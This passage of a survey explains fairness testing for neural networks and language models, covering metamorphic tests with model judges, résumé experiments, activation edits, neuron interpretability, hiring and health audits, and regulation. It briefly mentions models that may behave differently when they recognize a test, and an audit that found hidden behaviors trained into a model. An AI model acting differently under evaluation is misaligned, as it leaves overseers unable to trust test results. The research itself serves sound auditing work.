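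The ranking of the tools could also change. On German credit data, EIDIG had the best average rank under ideal conditions, at 2.2 compared with 2.6 for ADF and 2.8 for Aequitas. With label bias, EIDIG fell to 2.8 and the other two improved to 2.2. MAFT's near tie with EIDIG might also not hold for networks trained differently.

Du and Chen also used coverage to guide the tools and found that its usefulness for fairness testing depends on the criterion. Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy were generally associated with finding more discrimination, while the two boundary criteria tended to mislead the search. When only the hyperparameters varied, most of the correlations were weak.

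### What a count of discriminatory pairs measures

Many of these comparisons measure how many problems a tool has found by counting discriminatory inputs. In one case, adding CausalFT to NeuronFair raised the count from 3,020 to 3,440, and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* describes the difference as 420 more "fairness bugs".

The problem with this is that the number of discriminatory pairs depends on how finely the inputs are divided. The example network has roughly 2,200 such pairs if incomes and debts come in steps of 0.01 and more than 200,000 if they come in steps of 0.001, even though the network and the repair it needs are the same in both cases.

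The count also depends on where the search starts. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, point out that the number of cases grows linearly with the number of discriminatory inputs among the starting points. To find better starting points, they train a second model on the same data with the protected attribute altered, and look for people on whom the two models disagree. When four existing tools used these starting points, the average number of cases rose from 1,803 to 3,038, although the models under test were the same.

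Zhao and colleagues' results make it possible to compare the counts with the true extent of discrimination, because BoxQTE calculates the exact share of inputs that a model treats fairly. They asked it for up to a million cases per model and gave the other tools an hour:

| Model and protected attribute | Inputs treated fairly | Cases from BoxQTE | Cases from AFT | Cases from ExpGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
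| Credit risk, age | 99.96% | 999,987 | 66 | 1,930 |
| Reoffending, gender | 98.54% | 8,118 | 3,793 | 319 |
| Credit risk, gender | 97.81% | 999,997 | 142,362 | 45,311 |
| Bank marketing, age | 91.83% | 1,000,000 | 155,892 | 6,942 |

A tool can still find about a million cases of discrimination in a model that treats 99.96% of inputs fairly, because the model has so many possible inputs. The reoffending model discriminates on a much larger share of its inputs but has only six attributes, and BoxQTE found 8,118 cases. The bank model discriminates by age on nearly four times the share of inputs on which the credit model discriminates by gender, yet ExpGA found several times as many cases in the credit model.

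In Ko's terms, a discriminatory pair is a failure rather than a defect. A programmer can trace a thousand crashes to one faulty line and count one bug. There is no agreed way to do this for a network, because it would require knowing which pairs have the same cause. The lack of interpretability hardly slows the search for pairs, but it does limit fairness testing by making it hard to count the defects behind them.

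Some measures avoid part of the problem without identifying causes. Verifiers can report the share of inputs that a model treats fairly, and testers can rank cases by severity by counting how many different scores a person can receive. Checking a network again after retraining is also more informative than counting the cases used to retrain it. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* did this for four networks retrained with ADF or EIDIG. Their measured rates of discrimination had fallen, but the paper's tool still found a discriminatory pair in each.

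The benchmarks are also narrow. Most of these studies use the same few tables of census, credit and bank records, usually with small, fully connected networks. At a million inputs per second, a computer could try every possible input for the smallest of the eight datasets in about nine seconds, without a clever search. The largest would take about 130 years. Zhao and colleagues add that practitioners often prefer tree ensembles to neural networks for tables like these, so the standard benchmarks test networks on a task many developers would not use them for.

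## Experiments on language models, from changed prompts to changed representations

When a model takes rows of a table, a tester can change a person's group by editing one entry. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes a text (the *prompt*) and writes another text in reply. The prompt has no entry for sex or race, but the model can still infer them from proxies. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating the fairness of such models, lists names, hobbies and visual cues among these proxies. Testers often have to use proxies too. For instance, they may change the name Teresa to Khadija, which changes both the person's apparent religion and ethnicity.

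The replies also vary from run to run. Suppose a model recommends a candidate 90% of the time, whatever the name. If a tester runs it once for each of two names, the decisions will differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, although the name has no effect. So one differing pair doesn't prove discrimination here, although it did for the example network. The tester has to compare rates over many runs, or fix the random choices so that both prompts get the same ones. *Position* recommends fixing the random choices. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variation by running each question in a pilot sample 20 times.

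Even with the randomness fixed, a harmless rephrasing of the prompt can change a model's reply, so *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline. If changing the name reverses 6% of decisions and rewording the prompt reverses 5%, little of the 6% can be attributed to the name. Ren and colleagues used the same kind of control when they tested neuron coverage on transformers.

*Qistas* (2026), a fairness testing protocol, requires the two prompts in a pair to be identical to the byte except for one variable, and each to read naturally on its own. These requirements can conflict, since changing Teresa to Thomas also means changing "her" to "his" if the prompt is to read naturally.

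### A metamorphic test with a model as the judge

Free text needs a different oracle because two acceptable answers rarely match word for word. An earlier framework, METAL, counted any difference between two replies as bias. Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to their own prompts in *Meta-Fair*, and it flagged every pair. They therefore had one language model write the prompts and another judge most of the replies.

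Meta-Fair has 14 metamorphic relations. These six give an idea of the range:

| Relation | Example of a prompt pair | What counts as bias | Tests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attribute | Key skills of an engineer, or of a Catholic engineer | judge's verdict | 42% | 98% |
| Proper nouns | Business advice for Khadija, or for Teresa | judge's verdict | 14% | 87% |
| Sentence completion | The aspirations of a child, or of a child from a poor family | judge's verdict | 85% | 100% |
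| Inverted consistency, ranked list | Top three ways for a pansexual athlete to improve; then, does this advice suit an athlete? | judge's verdict | 20% | 74% |
| Score | Reliability of a homeless person, or of a landlord, from 1 to 5 | scores at least 3 apart | 3% | 92% |
| Prioritization | Rank nine leadership styles for a gay leader, or for a lesbian leader | rank correlation below 0.3 | 32% | 100% |

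The judge is instructed that changing the group does not justify any difference in tone, usefulness, structure or content. It labels each test biased, unbiased, indeterminable or invalid, and must cite evidence for a verdict of bias. The models under test must answer in lists of at most 100 words and leave out the person's group, to make their replies easier to judge.

To choose a judge, Romero-Arjona and colleagues labeled 470 tests by hand and compared nine models with their labels. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did best, matching the labels about 78% of the time. Since 65% of the tests were labeled unbiased, a judge that never found bias would have matched 65% of the time. A vote among three models did hardly better than Llama alone.

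The judges found more of the biased cases when they saw both replies in a pair, but they also raised more false alarms. On the seven relations that compare two replies, they caught 83% of the biased cases when they saw both replies, and 40% when they saw only the altered prompt and its reply. Their precision, the share of flagged cases that were actually biased, was 58% with both replies and 74% with one. The higher detection rate supports the basic idea of metamorphic testing, that comparing outputs is easier than judging one by itself.

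The main experiment ran 3,350 tests on each of 11 models and flagged 29% of the results, ranging from 21% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Two people then reviewed 670 of the flagged cases. The paper reports an average precision of 92%, but both reviewers initially agreed with the judge in only 533 cases, or 80%. Most of the gap comes from 86 invalid tests, which the 92% evidently excludes but which a developer using the tool would still have to deal with. The review covered only flagged cases, so it doesn't measure how much bias the judge missed.

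Some tests were invalid because they changed the question as well as the group. For example, a request for personal development tips "from a Taoist perspective" calls for different tips. Names also caused problems, because models interpreted "Krishna" and "Moses" as the religious figures. The paper gives "Karin" as a name that may suggest a Muslim man, but many readers would associate it with a Scandinavian woman.

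A valid test can still use a debatable oracle. In the experiments, 85% of the sentence-completion tests were flagged, and the reviewers confirmed every valid one they checked. But a model that mentions money when describing a poor child's hopes may be stereotyping or may be responding sensibly to the prompt. The rule that the group should make no difference is much easier to defend for a loan decision than for an open question that mentions the group.

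Romero-Arjona and colleagues also ran 134 tests ten times on each model to see how often the verdict changed. They measured this with Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if all ten verdicts agree and 0.47 if one differs from the other nine. The single-attribute relation averaged 0.52 bits and the score relation 0.10. The researchers attribute the stability of scores to their structured format, but the score relation flags only 3% of cases, so its verdicts would be consistent anyway.

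*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a larger experiment on metamorphic testing in general, which ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18% of the tests failed, and up to 80% failed for one relation. The paper also describes false positives as hard to avoid. A developer can respond to a failed test by rewriting the prompt or filtering the replies, but the cause may lie in the model's parameters.

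### Good scores on one try, less consistency over sixteen

Running each prompt only once can badly overstate a model's reliability, even on questions with a definite answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

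From the number of correct answers c out of six, they estimate how often four tries would all succeed:

```
chance that one try is right   = c / 6
chance that four are all right = (ways to choose 4 of the c correct answers) / (ways to choose 4 of the 6)
```

A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its chance of getting four out of four is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying this chance across the four variants gives the strictest score, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16:

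| Model | One try | Four tries at the same question | Four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The strict score is bound to be lower, and people would do poorly on it too. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only the questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed.

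The pattern of the failures matters more to a fairness tester than the size of the drop. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always repeats its answer to a given question, so rerunning the same prompt would reveal few of its mistakes, while close variants reveal more. Among the 12 best models, most of the four-question families with any failure had only one, and failing one variant only weakly predicted failing another. These questions don't concern protected groups, but if the pattern carries over, a model that treats two names alike in one wording of a prompt may treat them differently in another.

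### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a large effect of this kind in hiring. They gave language models real IT résumés, changed the name to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. The models answered yes or no, so no judge was needed. Each prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination, and the results average over all four.

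In this simple setting, the four open models they tested showed differences in interview rates of at most about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the difference for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

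The bias remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, which suggests that those phrases don't explain it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial bias disappear, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A tester would probably have struggled to predict this, and all of these models would have passed a test with the simple prompt. A model that can recognize a test may also behave differently in ordinary use, which makes its test results weaker evidence.

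Reading the models' written reasoning didn't help either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning, so the discrimination was visible only in the decisions.

Other studies mostly find bias in the same direction but of a different size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 paired applications through each of 14 models. Every model released since 2024 showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of at most 3 points in favor of Black-sounding names. For gender, the newer models with complete results either showed no gap or favored women by up to 5.8 points, whereas the older GPT-3.5-turbo favored men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several studies that found a preference for women and one with a contrasting result.

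*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) describes the findings from name swaps as conflicting. In one study of about 361,000 résumés, a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower. The studies use different candidates, prompts and outputs, so their disagreements need not come from the models. Given the results with Meta's careers page, a single figure for a model's bias seems to mean little without the exact prompt.

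### Neutralizing a direction in the activations

Because warnings in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word at each layer. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of change across such a list. If texts about Black and White people produce activations that differ on average along one direction, an experimenter can remove that difference while the model runs.

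They found the directions with a separate set of artificial prompts, which covered decisions such as hiring and credit. At each layer, the method works like this:

1. Average the activations for each of the two groups.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
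4. For every new activation list v, move its position along u to the midpoint:

```
v' = v − (v·u − b)·u
```

They did this for race and gender together, at every layer and every word.

We can apply the formula to the example network, leaving out the division in step 2. The applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 has activations of (0.8, 0) in group 0 and (0.4, 0.1) in group 1. If we use these as the two averages, u is about (0.97, −0.24) and b is about 0.57. The edit moves both activations to (0.6, 0.05), which gives a score of 0.05, so the network now approves the loan in either group.

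But the same edit makes other decisions worse. An applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.2 scored 1.1 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1 before the edit, and scores −0.09 and −0.02 after it. The network now refuses this strong applicant in both groups, because the direction consists mostly of the first neuron, which also measures ability to pay. A language model has far more dimensions, so its direction for race may overlap less with other features, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

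In the four open models, the edit reduced the bias to below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 in all. Karvonen and Marks checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma 2 lost 0.5, while the two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. Setting the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

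In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%, which is reassuring. But an edited model can accept the same number of people and choose worse candidates, and neither the acceptance rate nor MMLU measures this.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race by removing the names from the résumés and adding membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or location, so this difference alone doesn't show that the models inferred race. However, the edit removed most of the difference, even though the direction came from other prompts that signaled race through names. This is fairly good evidence that race was involved, and a test of inputs and outputs alone could not have provided it.

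The edit requires white-box access and examples labeled by group. Like a gradient search, it doesn't require knowing what individual neurons represent. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. They also cite less encouraging work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased race-related information from two smaller models. The erasure cut the bias by about half and generalized poorly to differently worded prompts. The later hiring studies measured only the models' decisions, so they provide no evidence for or against the edit.

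### Whether single neurons have a meaning

Subtracting averages only finds a concept the experimenter already has in mind. To discover unexpected rules, such as Pomerleau's grass, a tester would want to interpret the network's parts directly. For years, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to interpret. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

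The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. This list is easier to read, but it is an approximation of the network, much like the surrogate models that black-box testers use.

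In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The image classifier's last layer had seemed almost unreadable, but after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier mess to design problems and weak tools.

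For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from one open model, Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can output positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative halves separately. About 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. As of 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable.

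Cammarata explains many of the apparent mixtures by how neurons grow during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. But Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure changes with what counts as one job and with how many weak activations one includes, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

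In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Bible. In both cases, it pushes the model toward the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like a typical polysemantic one.

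Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also confirmed part of the older view, that facts are spread out, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

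Two other papers support working with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron-based descriptions can be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that people or programs can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active, and that few neurons matter at a time. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model they tested, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

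inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs for each word or piece of a word does fall with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job. It does mean that explaining a single decision of a large model could involve reading a great many of them.

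Researchers also risk finding meaning that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) take the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics falsely detected social emotions in a dead fish. They cite evidence that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A good description of a neuron should therefore predict new activations better than a description of something random would. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline. The commentator testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is also unknown whether the results hold for commercial models whose design is secret.

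### What testers could do with readable neurons

If most neurons respond mainly to one concept, a coverage tool could identify a neuron that no test had activated as the one for women's colleges, not just as neuron 3,369. The tester would then know to add a résumé that mentions a women's college.

Readable neurons could also help testers count defects. Suppose a hiring model treats the two résumés differently in each of 500 pairs. A tester could switch off a neuron that detects Black-sounding names and see which of the 500 differences disappear. Those that do probably share a cause. Because facts are spread over many neurons, the tester would often have to switch off a group of them and check what else the group does.

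Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried related methods on problems other than fairness. They selected neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that further training had put into a model. Fairness testers need something similar, a way to notice a rule that nobody thought to test for.

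## Audits of systems in use, and what practitioners report

Auditors of systems that companies already use rarely get to see the neurons and often cannot choose their own test inputs. They can instead send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a few details, such as the name. In the largest US study of first-round screening, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Such a study is a paired test of the whole hiring process. It records who gets a call back, so it can't separate the software's part in the decision from the recruiter's.

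Auditors can instead collect decisions about real applicants. These applicants differ in many ways at once, so the auditor compares rates between groups instead of decisions within pairs. The usual US measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Impact ratios catch some discrimination that paired tests miss. The postcode version of the example network has no discriminatory pairs, but its impact ratio for group 1 is 0.62. The ratio doesn't show what caused the gap, though, since lower incomes in group 1 could produce the same result.

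Because the tool may also be only one stage of the process, *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency. It cites Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that advertisements for science and technology careers reached fewer women even when the advertiser's targeting was gender-neutral. A screening tool that treats all its applicants alike can't correct for the absence of people who never saw the advertisement.

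### A hiring tool that passed when its results were pooled

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, audited about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications went through pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

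Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the results for all positions and found no gap that would prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled their data. The tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidance is to assess discrimination job by job.

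An invented example with two positions shows why this matters:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both pooled | 320 of 500 (64%) | 340 of 500 (68%) | 0.94 |

The finance position fails the four-fifths rule, but the warehouse position has four times as many applicants and dilutes the gap. To rule out chance, the researchers also required a statistically significant difference:

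```
z = (difference between the two selection rates) / √( p(1 − p) · (1/n1 + 1/n2) )
```

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of applicants. For the finance position, z is 0.2 / √(0.25 × 0.02), or about 2.8, which is above the usual limit of 1.96. Bommasani and colleagues say that a position has *adverse impact* on a group if it fails both tests. They found:

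| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the counts include a correction that limits their expected share to 5%. Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

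Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%. The summary also explains the effect of pooling differently, with an example in which a tool favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavors them for finance jobs, so the gaps cancel out. Since very few positions had adverse impact on White applicants, dilution probably explains more of the result than cancellation.

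The models received game results rather than names or race, so a tester would have had no protected attribute to change, whereas the laboratory tests of language models could swap the name on a résumé. The vendor also tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers it paid confirmed this for seven models. One possible reason for the remaining gaps is that the applicants differed from the people in the data used for those checks, but the study doesn't test this.

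About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. The data come from a single vendor, end in 2022, and don't measure how well anyone would have done the job. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

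The researchers also found a problem that testing one model at a time would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. If the decisions had been independent, each with the overall rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. The models may have made the same mistakes, or these people may have been weak candidates for all four jobs. To see whether anyone was shut out completely, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

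This last test was possible only because of cooperation from the vendor, which could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the results. In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), Bommasani says that more research of this kind is very unlikely without new policy, because researchers have no other way to get the data. The cause of the gaps is still unknown, and Dan Jurafsky, a co-author, says they can't be fixed until it is known.

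### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

An earlier audit did find the cause without anyone reading the model. Many US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a program of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

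The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care without using race, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

The researchers calculated that if Black and White patients at the cutoff for the program were equally sick, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

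The original algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a test against its own target. Even a complete explanation of its weights would have shown only that it predicted cost well. This is the specification problem again, and the researchers solved it with data on patients' health, which the algorithm's target had left out.

### What the rules ask for

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, though the law sets no minimum ratio. The calculations require the tool's outputs and people's demographic data, but not access to the model's internals.

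Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it covers their tools, and an outsider usually can't tell. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office criticized the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

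Even an employer that complies may miss the gaps described above. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and that the city's sample calculation appears to merge them. A tool could then pass for the same reason that pymetrics's tool did. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that this may give employers false confidence. Sarah Bana, one of the study's co-authors, says there that the hiring firm, rather than the vendor, faces the legal risk. But the judge in a lawsuit against Workday, a large software vendor, has ruled that a vendor can count as an employer under federal discrimination law if it screens applicants for its clients.

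The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for possible bias and document how they tested the system, but they normally assess their own compliance. Authorities can demand the documentation and the data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A neural network's source code would reveal little without the weights.

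The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date these duties would begin to apply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The technical details depend on European standards, and the standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. Until it is final, testers have no official European standard for which measure of bias to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

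### How lenders test

For about 50 years, US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate, and regulators routinely inspect them whether or not anyone has complained. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test their models. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a unit responsible for this testing.

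The unit usually starts by checking the model's inputs for protected attributes and close proxies. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of variables, in which red variables are banned and yellow ones need further analysis. Models that approve loans or set prices are also tested for unequal outcomes, often with the impact ratio.

If a model fails, the lender looks for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining. In the postcode version of the example network, removing the postcode would close the gap, because both groups have the same finances. A few described a more thorough search, in which the lender builds thousands of models and picks the fairest one that loses no more than 1% or 2% in performance. Both methods require control over training, but nobody has to interpret the weights.

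Missing demographic data is a bigger obstacle. Lenders are wary of asking customers their race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates can hide a gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If the two groups are the same size and the method mislabels a quarter of each at random, the measured rates are 55% and 45%. The ratio is then 0.82, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The problem extends beyond lending. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), UK government policy work has identified the lack of reliable demographic data as a major barrier to detecting bias.

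Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the people who build the models, because they fear that using it in development would itself be discrimination. One engineer said that model builders would only be told to change a model, without seeing the analysis it had failed. One of the lawyers said that explaining a model to a separate testing team takes a lot of time. This is partly because complex models are harder to explain, and partly because lenders choose to keep the teams apart.

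Interviewees often mentioned unclear requirements. Regulators have not specified how to measure unequal outcomes or how much performance a lender should give up to reduce them, and several interviewees wanted a number. Without one, executives can decide that a fairer model isn't worth the lost performance. One interviewee said model builders treat a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance measure as meaningful. Another described a lender that considers a model low-risk if its predicted default rates match each group's past rates. Like the health score, this check depends on whether past records are the right standard.

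Several interviewees said that this work would not happen without regulation. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed its lending regulation so that it no longer makes lenders liable for unequal outcomes they did not intend. Courts have consistently found that the underlying law still covers such outcomes, so lenders face some legal risk.

### What practitioners name as obstacles

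Outside lending, most developers have no examiner reviewing their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems. Awareness has grown and companies use more toolkits and guidelines, but practitioners still lack training, support from their organizations and tools that suit their daily work. The review covers privacy, safety and other topics as well as fairness, so it provides little evidence of how often opacity in particular hinders fairness testing.

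Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, provide counts from interviews with 26 practitioners. They asked separately about difficulties in applying fairness and in checking it:

| Obstacle | Named for applying fairness | Named for checking fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12 | 10 |
| The model itself | 3 | 4 |
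| Unclear definitions or metrics | 4 | 2 |
| Context and organization | no such category | 4 |
| No consistent way to evaluate | no such category | 3 |
| Lack of time | 1 | no such category |

The paper's abstract attributes unfairness to models that work as black boxes, but its interviewees mentioned data far more often. The row for the model itself includes made-up answers and trouble with fine-tuning as well as opacity. The row for data mostly concerns unbalanced or unrepresentative datasets and restricted access, so it doesn't measure how often testers lack data on people's race or sex. Only one person named lack of time as an obstacle, but 16 of the 26 said they did not consider fairness when weighing performance, usability and deadlines.

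Many of the interviewees had also done too little fairness testing to run into opacity. Only 3 used explicit fairness measures, 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness. One said that a model is fair if its accuracy is above 80%. One interviewee did run a proper metamorphic test, giving a chatbot the same query for Christians and for Muslims and comparing the answers. But practitioners who have never compared two groups haven't had to explain a gap between them. The low count for opacity therefore shows that other obstacles come first for these practitioners, and it could rise if they tested more.

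The interviewees volunteered through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the counts can't represent the whole industry. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* is narrower still, with 22 interviews at one South American software company in 2024. It lists five obstacles without counting how often each came up: poor or insufficiently diverse data, lack of time, lack of suitable tools and metrics, gaps in the team's knowledge, and black-box behavior. The quotations for black-box behavior are about models that made up answers, which a tester can notice without looking inside the model.

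Teams at this company tested by repeatedly adjusting models, creating artificial data for underrepresented groups and measuring accuracy. They rarely used the fairness testing tools that researchers have published. The study attributes this kind of gap partly to tools that are hard to learn, poorly documented and not regularly maintained. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, while the company's professional testers mainly helped define scenarios.
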